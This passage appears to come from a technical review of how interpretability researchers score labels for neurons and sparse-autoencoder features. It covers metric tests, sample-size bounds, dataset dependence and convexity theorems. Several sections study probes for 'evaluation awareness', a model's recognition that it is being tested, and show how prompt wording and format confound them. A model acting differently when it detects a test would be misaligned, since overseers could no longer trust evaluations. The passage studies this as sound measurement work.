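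Simulation scoring, which Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023 for language models, covers more of a unit's behaviour. A second language model reads the label and predicts how strongly the unit will activate on each token of a text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Predicting activations for every text would take too much compute, so evaluators commonly use "top-and-random" sampling, in which half of the texts contain the unit's strongest activations and half are chosen at random.

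The research group EleutherAI uses a task that takes less compute, in which the model only has to pick out the texts that activate the unit. The activating texts come from every tenth of the activation range, so they include weak activations, and the rest are random texts that don't activate the unit. In a variant called fuzzing, certain tokens in each text are marked, and the model judges whether those tokens activate the unit.

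With all these methods, the score depends on the label and the model that applies it as well as on the unit, a problem that Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*. A low score can mean that the unit matches no human concept, that its label is poor, or that the scoring model applied a good label incorrectly.

### Two tests for the scores themselves

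Oikarinen and colleagues turned the pets example into two tests for any score. Both start from a unit and its best available label. The missing-labels test deletes each positive label with probability one half, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds positive labels to random inputs until there are about twice as many, which imitates a label that is too broad. A sensible score should fall in both tests. The researchers rescaled every score to run from 0 to 1 and counted how often it fell by more than 0.001.

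The tests covered real units in eight settings, spanning vision and language models, and ideal simulated units that match their concept perfectly. To pass, a score had to decrease in more than 90% of cases in every test. The table gives the results for real units and a further comparison on units whose concept is known. "Roles swapped" means the label predicts whether the unit is active, instead of the unit predicting the label.

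| Score | Fell with missing labels | Fell with extra labels | Known concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98.7% | 0% | 0.672 |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.804 |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.814 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.814 |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.722 |
| AUROC | 52.8% | 100.0% | 0.757 |
| AUROC, roles swapped | 95.0% | 59.2% | 0.765 |
| AUPRC | 99.2% | 95.6% | 0.690 |
| AUPRC, roles swapped | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.841 |
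| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.877 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.661 |
| Rank (Spearman) correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% | 0.085 |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0.867 |

Five of the 18 scores tested passed: F1, IoU, correlation, cosine similarity, and AUPRC with the roles of unit and label swapped. Ordinary AUPRC narrowly failed, and only for ideal units whose concept covers about half of the data. Doubling the number of examples labelled with such a concept makes the labels cover almost all of the data, so precision is close to 1 at any threshold.

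Deleting and adding labels at random may seem unlike the mistakes people make, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests on an ImageNet classifier using real narrower and broader categories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy. The five scores that had passed still fell for more than 90% of units, and precision still never fell when the label became broader.

Most of the failures come from rare concepts. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pictures show a cat, 50 of those cats are black, and a unit is active on exactly the 100 cat pictures. The label "black cat" is wrong about half of the pictures that activate the unit, and its F1 is 0.67. But its accuracy is 0.995, because the 9,900 pictures without cats all count as agreement. Its AUROC is about 0.997, because only 50 of the 9,950 pictures without a black cat activate the unit.

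The rarer the concept, the less accuracy and AUROC change when labels are missing. Suppose cats appear in one picture out of a thousand and a unit activates on exactly those pictures. Deleting half of the cat labels lowers accuracy by 0.0005 and AUROC by about 0.00025, while F1 falls by a third and IoU by a half, as they would at any frequency. AUROC is more sensitive to labels that are too broad, and drops to 0.75 when half of the labelled pictures leave the unit inactive. If the unit's activations are instead treated as the ground truth and the labels as the predictions, AUROC is sensitive to narrow labels and insensitive to broad ones. The choice of metric matters especially for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), whose training encourages features to activate rarely.

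Top-and-random sampling makes correlation unreliable for a similar reason. The tests used 25 of the strongest activations and 25 random inputs. If a concept applies to 1% of inputs, doubling its positive labels wrongly marks another 1%, and the chance that 25 random inputs include at least one of these is about 22%. For ideal units at this frequency, doubling the labels lowered the score in 22.6% of trials. In the rest, the sample contained almost no evidence that the label was too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why Huang and colleagues found low F1 scores for labels that had done very well in simulation scoring.

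### Which score to use

Passing the two tests is a minimum requirement. For the comparison in the table's last column, Oikarinen and colleagues used units whose concept is known, such as the output neuron for a class in an image classifier. They scored every unit against every candidate concept and used AUPRC to measure how consistently the correct pairs scored higher than the incorrect ones. A perfect AUPRC is 1, and guessing gives about 0.

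Correlation did best, at 0.877. The researchers suggest that scores that use a threshold do somewhat worse because they discard how strong the activations are, and because no single threshold percentile suits every unit. Cosine similarity came close to correlation, but its performance collapsed when the researchers added 1 to every activation of a set of units, while every other score stayed the same. This is a serious flaw because the next layer can absorb such a constant, so it has no functional importance.

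The comparison's results don't fully match those of the two tests. Recall failed the missing-labels test badly but scored within 0.01 of F1. Ordinary AUPRC almost passed both tests but scored well below recall. Oikarinen and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on the ranking, because output neurons may differ systematically from the hidden units researchers usually want to explain.

The best score also depends on the claim. Correlation works well for choosing among candidate labels, but it doesn't determine which inputs lie in the activation region. Someone who claims that a unit separates a concept should give a threshold and report the F1 or IoU at that threshold. Precision and recall are worth reporting too, because an F1 of 0.67 can mean that half of the inputs that activate the unit lack the concept, or that the unit misses half of the inputs that contain it.

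### Human ratings across all activations

A score such as correlation needs labels for inputs that leave the unit inactive, and these are expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of labelling 50,000 images for one unit and one label at about $600, and describes a way to estimate the correlation from far fewer ratings.

Part of the saving comes from choosing the images well. A small random sample may contain no example of a rare concept, so the researchers sampled an image more often if its activation and SigLIP's guess about the concept suggested that it would contribute heavily to the correlation. They then weighted the images to correct for their unequal chances of selection, which kept the estimate unbiased.

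Raters also make mistakes, on about 23% of images in this study. If 10 of 1,000 images show a concept, raters with this error rate would tick about 8 of the 10, but also about 228 of the other 990, so roughly 97% of the ticks would be wrong. The study therefore used Bayes' rule to combine several ratings with a prior probability that the concept is present. With a prior of 5%, three raters who all tick an image raise the probability to only about 66%, whereas a majority vote would treat the concept as certainly present.

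Together, the two techniques cut the cost about 40-fold, to $2.16 for each pair of a neuron and a label. This let the researchers test five labelling methods on 100 neurons from each of two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16. The best method, Linear Explanations, had average correlations of only 0.18 on ResNet-50 and 0.25 on ViT-B-16. MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, which use large language models to write descriptions, scored between 0.09 and 0.13, no better than simpler methods. The researchers attribute this to uneven quality and a focus on the strongest activations, which produces labels too specific for the weaker ones. Of the five methods, only Linear Explanations is designed to fit the whole range of activations.

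Its lead calls for some caution because the version in the study chooses labels with SigLIP, which also supplied the prior probabilities for these results. The supplement to *Beyond Top Activations* reports that the method's correlations fell to 0.13 and 0.10 when every image had the same prior. Its advantage over the runner-up, CLIP-Dissect, was then no longer statistically significant, but it still did significantly better than both methods based on language models.

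In the supplement, SigLIP's labels alone were about as accurate as 800 human ratings per neuron. The researchers recommend relying on SigLIP when there are fewer than about 100 human ratings. Combining the two works best between 100 and 1,000 ratings, and human ratings alone work best above 1,000.

A correlation of 0.2 between a label and a unit's activation means that a linear prediction from the label explains about 4% of the variance in activation. Rating errors probably lower the correlation, and a yes-or-no label cannot capture differences in activation strength among inputs that have the concept. Limiting the label to a single concept also lowers the correlation. In an automated evaluation on ResNet-50, the correlation for Linear Explanations rose from 0.24 with one concept per neuron to 0.38 with a weighted sum of between four and five concepts, which still leaves about 86% of the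 variance unexplained.

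## Choosing probe data and knowing how far a score carries

An evaluator computes a score such as F1 on one collection of inputs, but someone who reports that a neuron represents dogs usually means that it also tracks dogs in pictures outside that collection. Statistics can justify this generalization if the probe data are a random sample of the pictures the claim covers. If the data come from somewhere else, collecting more of them doesn't justify it.

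### How many inputs a score needs

Yan and colleagues treat labelling a unit as learning in reverse, which lets them apply a result from learning theory. A classifier may do worse on new examples than on its training examples, because training selected it partly for chance success on those examples. Similarly, the label that scores best on the probe data may owe part of its score to chance. If the probe data are a random sample, the same mathematics limits how large that part can be.

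Take accuracy and a single concept. On each of n independently drawn inputs, the unit and the label either agree or disagree, so the measured accuracy is an average of n yes-or-no outcomes. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average strays from its true value. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

r = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

For 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) and an error of at most 0.05, n has to be about 740.

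A search over many concepts gives luck more chances. The probability that at least one of several estimates is badly off is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities, which is known as the union bound. Yan and colleagues therefore allow each of the |C| candidate concepts a failure probability of δ/|C|. All the estimates are then accurate at once to within

r = √( ln(2|C|/δ) / 2n )

With 1,000 candidate labels, the number of probe examples needed is n = ln(40,000) / (2 × 0.05²), or about 2,120. The winning label's measured accuracy may be too high by up to r = 0.05, and the best label's may be too low by up to r, so the winner's true accuracy is within 2r, or 0.1, of the best available.

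Testing a thousand concepts instead of one less than triples the number of inputs needed, because that number grows logarithmically with the number of candidates. Comparing 10,000 units with 1,000 concepts each takes only about 3,960 inputs. But the bound holds only if the list of candidates is fixed before anyone looks at the data. It doesn't cover a label that a language model writes after reading a unit's strongest activations, because the list of possible labels is open-ended. Scoring the finished label on fresh inputs solves this, since the label then counts as a single concept and 740 inputs are enough.

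Other scores use only some of the inputs, so they need larger samples. For precision, recall and IoU, n counts only the inputs in the score's denominator. For AUROC, the bound replaces n with nρ(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of inputs that have the concept. The table gives the sample needed for 1,000 candidates, 95% confidence and an error of 0.05, assuming the unit is active on 5% of inputs and the concept is present in 0.1%.

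| Score | Inputs needed |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2,120 |
| Precision | about 42,000 |
| IoU | about 42,000 |
| Recall | about 2.1 million |
| AUROC | about 2.1 million |

Accuracy barely depends on whether a unit detects a rare concept. Here, it is 0.951 if the unit is active on every instance of the concept and 0.949 if it is active on none. Distinguishing these cases means estimating accuracy to within about 0.001, and the bound then requires 5.3 million inputs.

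These are worst-case figures. With 50,000 images, the size of ImageNet's validation set, the AUROC for such a concept could be off by as much as 0.33 under the bound, which is most of the gap between a useless unit and a perfect one. To measure the errors in practice, Yan and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets at each sample size and recorded the error that 95% of them stayed below. For a concept present in 5% of inputs, the error shrank fastest for accuracy, then AUROC, and more slowly for precision, recall and IoU, which were about equal. For a concept present in 0.1%, AUROC and recall had much larger errors than precision and IoU. Yan and colleagues suggest using a metric other than AUROC in such cases.

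That advice is less helpful than it seems. In the rare-concept simulation, the unit was active on 90% of the concept's instances but on 5% of all inputs, so recall was 0.9 and precision and IoU were both about 0.018. A sample of 10,000 inputs would contain about 10 instances of the concept and 500 inputs that activate the unit. The standard error would be about 0.09 for recall and 0.006 for precision. Precision has the smaller error only because precision itself is so low. Relative to the true value, the error is about a third for precision and a tenth for recall. Whichever score one uses, estimating it reliably for a rare concept requires more examples of that concept.

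In a further simulation with 1,000 candidate concepts, the gap between the chosen concept and the best one shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the theory predicts, so halving the gap takes about four times as much data. Yan and colleagues also labelled a ResNet-50 neuron with CLIP-Dissect, which uses an image–text model in place of human labels. As the number of images rose from 100 to 50,000, the neuron's label changed from "merchandising" to "slogan" and then to "signage".

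### A set of plausible labels

When several labels score almost equally well, reporting only the winner hides that a slightly different sample would have produced a different one. Yan and colleagues propose reporting a set of labels instead. Their method, Bootstrap Explanation, draws K new datasets from the probe data with replacement, each as large as the original, so some inputs appear several times and others not at all. It labels the unit once on each dataset and counts how often each label wins. It adds labels to the set, most frequent first, until they account for at least t of the K runs. Yan and colleagues used K = 100 and t = 95.

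On ResNet-50, the most frequent label was chosen in an average of 79.2% of the runs with Network Dissection and 66.9% with CLIP-Dissect. Covering 90% of the runs took an average of 2.08 labels with Network Dissection and 3.11 with CLIP-Dissect. Yan and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection is more stable because it uses the location of a concept within the picture. This can't be the whole explanation, because Network Dissection was less stable on ConvNeXt-Base, where its most frequent label was chosen in only 27.8% of the runs, against 53.7% for CLIP-Dissect. Repeating the labelling adds little computing time because the network's activations have to be computed only once, and 100 runs of CLIP-Dissect took only about 30% longer than one.

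Yan and colleagues also prove a theorem on how likely the set is to contain the right label, c\*. It assumes that c\* is among the candidates and that its true score exceeds every other candidate's by a margin Δ. If sampling error moves no score by more than Δ/2, c\* still scores highest, so the general bound gives an upper limit p on the probability that a run returns a wrong label.

The theorem's formula differs between the main text and the appendix, and neither version is what the argument supports, so it is worth deriving. The labels in the set S account for at least t runs. If c\* is not in S, all of those runs returned a wrong label. The set can therefore miss c\* only if at least t of the K runs were wrong. If the runs are independent and each is wrong with probability at most p, then

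P(c\* ∈ S) ≥ Σ C(K, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ᴷ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to t − 1

where C(K, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of K. This is the probability that fewer than t runs are wrong.

The sum in the main text stops much earlier. With K = 100 and a set that accounts for 95 runs, it gives the probability that at most four runs are wrong, which is 0.44 when p is 0.05. That bound is true but needlessly weak, and it drops to zero for a set that contains every label the runs returned. The appendix also mistakenly swaps p and 1 − p, so its bound is close to zero when the runs are reliable and above 0.99 when they are wrong 99% of the time.

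The corrected formula has the opposite problem. Even if half of all runs are wrong, it puts the chance of missing c\* below one in 10²². No probe set of ordinary size could support such confidence. The formula assumes that the runs are independent, but all 100 resample the same probe data. Suppose that one probe set in twenty is so skewed towards a wrong label that nearly every resample returns it, and that the other nineteen almost never produce a wrong label. A single run is then wrong about 5% of the time, but the set of labels also misses c\* about 5% of the time, because the runs tend to be wrong together.

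A weaker guarantee holds without independence. If a bootstrap run is wrong with probability q, averaged over possible probe sets, then Kq runs are wrong on average, and by Markov's inequality the chance that t or more are wrong is at most Kq/t. For q = 0.05, this is 5.3%. But we can't get q from the theorem, because its p is the error rate for a fresh sample from the population, while each bootstrap run resamples the same probe set.

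The margin Δ is also unknown, and p depends heavily on it. For accuracy, p is 2|C|·exp(−nΔ²/2). With 10,000 inputs and 1,000 candidates, a margin of 0.05 gives a p of about 0.7%, but a margin of 0.02 gives a value far above 1, which provides no guarantee. Candidates such as "plant" and "potted plant" will often be that close. The set of labels is still useful for describing how much the answer depends on the particular sample, but we can't justify attaching a coverage probability to it.

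### When the inputs come from somewhere else

Everything so far concerns inputs drawn from the same distribution as the probe data. In the pneumonia example, a researcher who doubled the number of films from the same hospitals would find the same link between opacities and hospital markings and become more confident in the wrong label.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how easily this happens in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They gave the language model BERT about 625,000 sentences from Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels. For a given neuron in the final layer, they read the ten sentences in a collection that activated it most. In the Quora data, neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. Its top sentences from one of the Wikipedia sets described historical events and began with dates, and those from the novels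 described characters pulling objects out of pockets and briefcases.

Someone who looked at only one collection could have confidently labeled a neuron. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons, compared with 14% of the sets of random sentences. But each neuron averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Random directions had just as many patterns, so finding one was no evidence that BERT used the neuron for anything specific.

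Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion by the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together in activation space, and each collection occupies its own part of the space. The sentences that lie furthest along any direction within one collection are therefore likely to be neighbours and to resemble each other. This leads to a distinction between three ways a concept can be present:

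- A *local* concept is a cluster of similar sentences. No direction leads to more and more of them.
- A *dataset-level* concept has a direction, but following it leads to more of the concept only in the part of the space that a particular dataset occupies.
- A *global* concept has a direction that works from any starting point.

To look for directions of the last two kinds, they sorted each collection's sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from group to group. Within a single collection, this happened for 23–30% of neuron–word pairs, against 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs. So most of the apparent word directions were specific to a dataset. The 1.9% are probably real, because in most of them the word's frequency moved the same way in all four collections, whereas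 unrelated trends would agree only one time in eight.

Part of the illusion comes from ranking sentences separately within each dataset. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared two datasets, the ranges of a neuron's ten strongest activations overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, every top sentence from one dataset activated the neuron more than any sentence from the other. A single high threshold for all the text would have excluded the weaker pattern from the activation region. This is another reason to state the threshold and apply the same one to every dataset.

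Even a label chosen by a score can depend on the probe data. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran Network Dissection on 123 neurons of a scene classifier, once with each of two labelled image collections, ADE20k and Pascal. For 60 of the neurons, the two labels were very different. One neuron was a "pool table" detector according to ADE20k and a "horse" detector according to Pascal. The label from one collection usually scored below the 0.04 cut-off on the other, which suggests that the neurons were not simply polysemantic.

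They also fitted a direction for each of 32 concepts on each collection. The directions classified their own collections well, with an average AUROC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal. But the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. In a space with many dimensions, quite different directions can sort the same pictures correctly, so both directions can still be accurate on their own collections. But they classify many other points in the space differently, and at most one of them can approximate the concept there.

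Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the makeup of the collections is responsible. For instance, dogs appear in 12% of the pictures in Pascal and 0.5% of those in ADE20k. They advise choosing probe data that resemble the network's training data, which is sensible for finding out what a unit learned to do. Someone who will rely on the label elsewhere, such as at a new hospital, also needs probe data from there.

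These studies used older and smaller networks, but the problem persists in recent ones. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (*Do vision models know that three is three?*, 2026) tested whether 46 image networks represent the step from "two" to "three" as the same direction for handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and spheres. Within one kind of image, they matched each picture of two with a similar picture of three, subtracted the activation vectors, and checked whether the differences were aligned. They then tested the direction from one kind of image on another. The table shows how often the alignment was distinguishable from chance for six of their concepts.

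| Change | Within one kind of image | Across kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Two to three | 100% | 46.9% |
| Clean to dirty | 99.5% | 51.8% |
| Dry to wet | 97.8% | 18.3% |
| Ancient to modern | 100% | 81.7% |
| Bright to dark | 99.5% | 77.2% |
| Cooked to raw | 97.8% | 44.7% |

The left-hand column corresponds to dataset-level directions and the right-hand one to something closer to global directions. Being distinguishable from chance is also a weak test. In one version of SigLIP, the direction found on fingers had an average cosine of 0.86 with other finger pictures and only 0.30 with handwritten digits, yet the second figure still counted as a success. But networks with stronger directions within each kind of image also tended to have directions that carried over better to other kinds, so the split may shrink as networks improve.

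For SAE features, the evidence is mixed. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested Gemma-3-27B features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose published labels described a topic or meaning. These features failed to activate on the same content up to four times as often in Serbian as in an English rewording, and up to 1.35 times as often in Cyrillic script as in Latin script, although the two scripts matched letter for letter. Karne treats the fourfold figure as an upper limit, because selecting features that were active on the English original favours the English rewording. But nothing in the labels indicated the gap, so a person using a "violent content" feature to monitor Serbian text would have no reason to expect it.

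*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) labeled features from an SAE for a 70-billion-parameter model using one set of chatbot conversations, and the features had similar F1 scores on three datasets with very different content. This result is more encouraging than the previous one, but the two are compatible, because a change of subject matter may alter activations much less than a change of language.

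### More inputs or more kinds of input

A common check on a direction is to compute it separately from two halves of the probe data and compare the results. *From Stories to Features* (2026) did this for 1,036 concepts, using 500 stories per half for each end of a concept, such as warmth and coldness. The sampling noise was small enough to distinguish every concept's direction from its nearest neighbour's. This is a good check on sample size, but it can't reveal quirks in how the stories were produced, because both halves share them.

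Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much the wording of prompts affects a probe for evaluation awareness, a language model's recognition that someone is testing it. Researchers usually compute a direction for this concept by subtracting the average activation on ordinary prompts from the average on prompts that announce a test. Noël wrote six test announcements and six ordinary framings, and used all 36 pairings with the same tasks. Two directions built from the same pair of framings, but from different halves of the tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions built from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.37, which corresponds to an angle of about 68 degrees.

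One task was already enough to reproduce a pair's direction almost exactly, so adding tasks could not close the gap. For a claim about tests in general, a thousand tasks in one wording are close to a sample of one. The wording also affected conclusions about models. Researchers had compared models by how well such a direction separates test prompts from ordinary ones. Across four sizes of the same model, the correlation between this score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the wording. Noël estimates that a fair comparison of models needs at least nine or ten wordings, but studies normally use one.

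Other choices have smaller but similar effects. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026), directions for the same concept had an average cosine of 0.667 when different language models wrote the contrasting texts. In *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors* (2025), directions for chest X-ray findings had a cosine of about 0.97 within each of two public datasets and 0.41 between them. The X-ray study takes 0.41 as a sign that the directions generalise, since random ones would score near zero. The directions do share something, but they are 66 degrees apart, so much of each could still reflect features specific to its dataset, such as hospital markings.

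It is better to split the probe data by whatever the label should hold across, such as topic, than to split it at random. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) partly does this by keeping all the texts on a topic in the same half, so that shared topics cannot inflate the agreement between the halves. One can also group the data by wording, text generator or hospital. Low agreement then shows that the probe data contain too few kinds of input, a problem that a random split would hide.

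### Probe data that do not give the label away

Even varied probe data can mislead if the positive and negative examples differ in something other than the concept. Noël looked at 400 prompts that several studies had used to score evaluation awareness. The "test" prompts were artificial multiple-choice questions, and the others were real requests from users. A classifier that used only which words each prompt contained separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" indicated a test, while "write" and "me" indicated a real request. Any unit that responds to multiple-choice questions would score well on these data.

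A word-counting classifier of this kind is a quick first check on any set of texts. Noël also recommends scoring a meaningless direction, made by the same procedure after randomly shuffling which prompts count as positive. Such directions reached between 70% and 116% of the scores reported in one published study. They scored this high partly because the method keeps the best result from all of a model's layers.

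If a surface feature predicts the label, one can vary it independently of the concept. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) collected four groups of prompts: test questions in benchmark format, test material in conversational form, real requests in conversational form, and real requests rewritten in benchmark format. Devbunova first trained a linear probe (a direction and a threshold fitted to labelled activation vectors) in the usual way, on test questions in benchmark format and real requests in conversational form. It classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests, but none of the conversational test material. After training on all four groups, it misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten requests and recognised all of the conversational test material.

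This rules out format as the explanation for the second probe's success, but not the source of the prompts. All the real requests, rewritten or not, came from one collection of chatbot conversations, and all the conversational test material came from one dialogue dataset. A probe that only distinguished the two collections would do equally well. Ruling this out would require real requests from several sources and test material from several others.

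For images, one can look for negative examples that differ only in the concept. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) describes a neuron that several methods labelled "trichoscopic close-up", after a technique for photographing hair and scalp under magnification. The contrasting pictures had been taken with the same technique, so the label did not distinguish them from the pictures that activated the neuron most strongly.

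In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) describe a fuller method for building probe data for abstract concepts in text, and apply it to ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They first wrote a definition, labelled examples independently, and revised the definition wherever it didn't match how they had decided. They then took 30,000 short passages from old books as templates. For each template, a language model wrote one passage with the concept and one without it, both using the template's sentence structure. In one pair, the passage with ambition has Jake announcing that he aims to reach a million followers, and the passage without it has Sarah posting that she needs her followers to see something. The setting changed regularly between work, sport, politics and other fields.

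The researchers used a second prompt to relabel every passage according to the definition, and kept only pairs whose passages received opposite labels. As a result, each sentence structure appears equally often with and without the concept. They also removed every pair in which either passage named the concept or a close synonym, such as "ambitious" or "aspire". Each finished dataset contains between 8,296 and 15,350 passages.

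The researchers checked the automatic labels against their own and found them 92–98% accurate. Four people labelled the passages for ambition and envy, and their agreement was substantial, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.75 (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But the researchers dropped the passages on which people were divided or unsure before measuring accuracy, so the figures for these two concepts, 98% and 93%, apply only to clear cases. Only one person labelled the passages for investigation and democracy.

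Although the sentences had matching structures, a probe could still usually predict the label from their vocabulary. Abdelwahab and colleagues averaged the vectors that Llama-3-8B assigns to individual tokens before any of its layers has processed them. This average contains no information about word order or context, yet a probe trained on it detected ambition with 87% accuracy. A probe on the last token's activation vector reached 91–92% in the middle and final layers. The researchers interpret the 87% result as a sign that simple averaging is enough to detect a concept in a short text. It also means that a unit that responds only to words about goals and achievement could score almost as well as one that responds to ambition.

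Some of this is unavoidable, since people do describe ambition with particular words. But the instructions for the negative passages made it worse by requiring the language model to make each one completely irrelevant to the concept and avoid even its opposite. The data therefore probably contain few near misses, such as a passage about a man who has no wish for promotion or a sales target that nobody cares about. A unit that tracks ambition should stay inactive on both, while a unit that tracks the vocabulary of success would probably respond to them. Adding such passages, along with ambitious characters described in plain words, would make the probe data much better at distinguishing the two kinds of unit.

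## When one neuron or several can meet each criterion

A unit can score badly on good probe data even if nothing went wrong in training, because its activation region can take only certain shapes and some concepts don't fit any of them. Zhang and colleagues worked out which concepts one ReLU neuron can match, which need a combination of neurons, and which no combination can match. Their theorems apply in the space of activation vectors and assume that each neuron's boundary can lie anywhere in that space.

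### Flat boundaries and convex hulls

A ReLU neuron is active on one side of a flat boundary, which in a plane is a straight line. The region for a combination of neurons is therefore what is left after each neuron's boundary cuts off one side.

Such a region is always convex, meaning that the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. If a neuron's score w·x + b is positive at two points, it is also positive at every point between them, because the score there is a weighted average of the two scores. The same holds for every other neuron in the combination.

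The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex set that contains it. If the examples of a concept are nails in a board, their convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Any convex region that covers all the nails also covers that whole area, so any ReLU neuron or combination of neurons that covers a concept also covers its convex hull.

This limits separation and approximation but never detection, which an always-active unit passes.

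### When separation is possible

Let C be a concept and D the rest of the data. Zhang and colleagues prove that one neuron can separate C from D exactly when their hulls don't overlap. If a neuron separates them, its active and inactive sides are both convex, so the active side contains the hull of C and the inactive side contains the hull of D. The two sides don't overlap, so the hulls don't either. Conversely, if the hulls don't overlap, the boundary can be the perpendicular bisector of the segment joining their closest pair of points. Neither hull can cross this boundary, because it would then contain a point even closer to the other hull.

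A combination of neurons requires only the weaker condition that the hull of C contain no point of D, so other data may surround the concept on all sides. The combination is built by placing a boundary between the hull of C and each point of D, which needs at most one neuron per point if the data are finite. With infinitely many points, each boundary also excludes a neighbourhood of its point, and a compactness argument shows that finitely many boundaries are enough. If a point of D lies inside the hull of C, every combination that covers C also includes that point.

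With infinite data, both conditions must also include the limit points of D, because a combination's region never includes its own edge. A finite probe set has no limit points, so it doesn't need this addition.

Under this condition, if pictures of dogs form a cluster in the plane and pictures of other animals form a ring around it, no single neuron separates the dogs, but three or more might. But if the positions are reversed, with the dogs in the ring and the other animals in the middle, no number of neurons is enough.

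### A concept in two pieces

The same thing can happen on a line. Suppose a concept applies from 0 to 1 and from 3 to 4, other data lie between 1.5 and 2.5, and the whole space runs from −5 to 5. Convex regions on a line are intervals, and any interval that covers the concept also covers all the other data, so no combination separates the concept from them.

To find the best approximation, we weight the space evenly, so a length of 1 has a weight of 0.1. A combination active from 0 to 4 covers the whole concept but wrongly includes 1 to 3, for an error of 0.2. A combination active only from 0 to 1 misses half of the concept, for an error of 0.1. No interval has a smaller error, so 0.1 is the irreducible error. In general, leaving out the shorter piece of such a concept gives a smaller error than including the gap whenever the gap is longer than that piece.

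If the data are spread evenly over the three stretches, both combinations have a separation error of one third, but the one with the larger approximation error has the higher F1. It covers the whole concept, with a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.8. The combination that a judge would choose by approximation error misses half of the concept's examples. It has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2, so its F1 is 0.67.

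Zhang and colleagues prove that combinations can approximate a concept to any accuracy if and only if the concept differs from some convex set only on a set of zero weight. Given such a convex set, one can take a closed and bounded part that holds nearly all of its weight, then enclose that part in flat-sided regions that shrink onto it.

For the converse, suppose there are combinations with errors below 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. These errors have a finite sum, so the set of points that infinitely many of the combinations misclassify has zero weight. At every other point, the combinations agree with the concept from some stage onwards. Let K be the set of points that every combination includes from some stage onwards. K agrees with the concept except on a set of zero weight. K is also convex, because once every later combination includes two points, it also includes every point between them.

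Whether a gap matters therefore depends on the weighting. If only the data had weight and none of it lay between 1 and 3, the region from 0 to 4 would fit the concept perfectly.

If a concept is in two pieces, we can use two combinations and count an input as an instance if either is active. This works here, but the number of pieces must be limited. Without a limit, freely placed boundaries could put a tiny region around each example and fit any labels, as long as no example has the same activation vector as a non-example. A perfect score would then not be evidence of how the network organises the concept.

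How often real concepts are split into separate regions is an empirical question. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed that natural concepts, the kind that many languages have a word for, form convex regions in the spaces in which people represent similarity. Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues tested a similar idea on neural networks in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2023). They took pairs of inputs that a model assigned to the same class and picked ten evenly spaced points between the two activation vectors. They then ran the rest of the network from each point and counted how often the model still predicted that class. Class regions were approximately convex in models of images, audio, human movement, text and medical images, and fine-tuning generally made them more so.

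This is encouraging but weaker than the theorems require. The classes were the model's own predictions, which must form convex regions in the last layer because the final classifier is linear. A human concept that the model was never trained to predict may not form a convex region. An average over sampled pairs can also be high even if some non-examples lie inside the hull.

### How many neurons it takes

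Even a convex concept may need many neurons if its edge is curved. Six boundaries placed evenly around a disc form a hexagon with an area about 10% larger than the disc's, and twelve reduce the excess to 2.3%. Zhang and colleagues give a general rate for a concept that lies in a flat r-dimensional part of the space, with r at least 2. If the weight is spread over that part with a continuous, positive density, then for every sufficiently large m some combination of at most m neurons satisfies

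e_app ≤ ν(C Δ K) + A·m^(−2/(r−1))

Here K is any convex body with a smooth boundary that curves everywhere. The first term is the error from using K in place of the concept. The constant A depends on K, r and the weighting, but not on m.

Halving the second term requires 2^((r−1)/2) times as many neurons. That is about 1.4 times as many in the plane, 32 times as many in 11 dimensions, and about 10^115 times as many in 768 dimensions, the length of the DINOv3 vectors in the Imagenette experiments. The bound is therefore of no practical use for a concept that extends in all of those dimensions. Separation can take far fewer neurons, because the boundaries only need to be accurate where there are other data.

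Zhang and colleagues checked the predicted rate of error reduction on artificial concepts in 4, 8 and 16 dimensions. They built regions from up to 1,024 evenly spread boundaries, without training an SAE. The error fell at least as fast as predicted, and it fell more slowly in higher dimensions.

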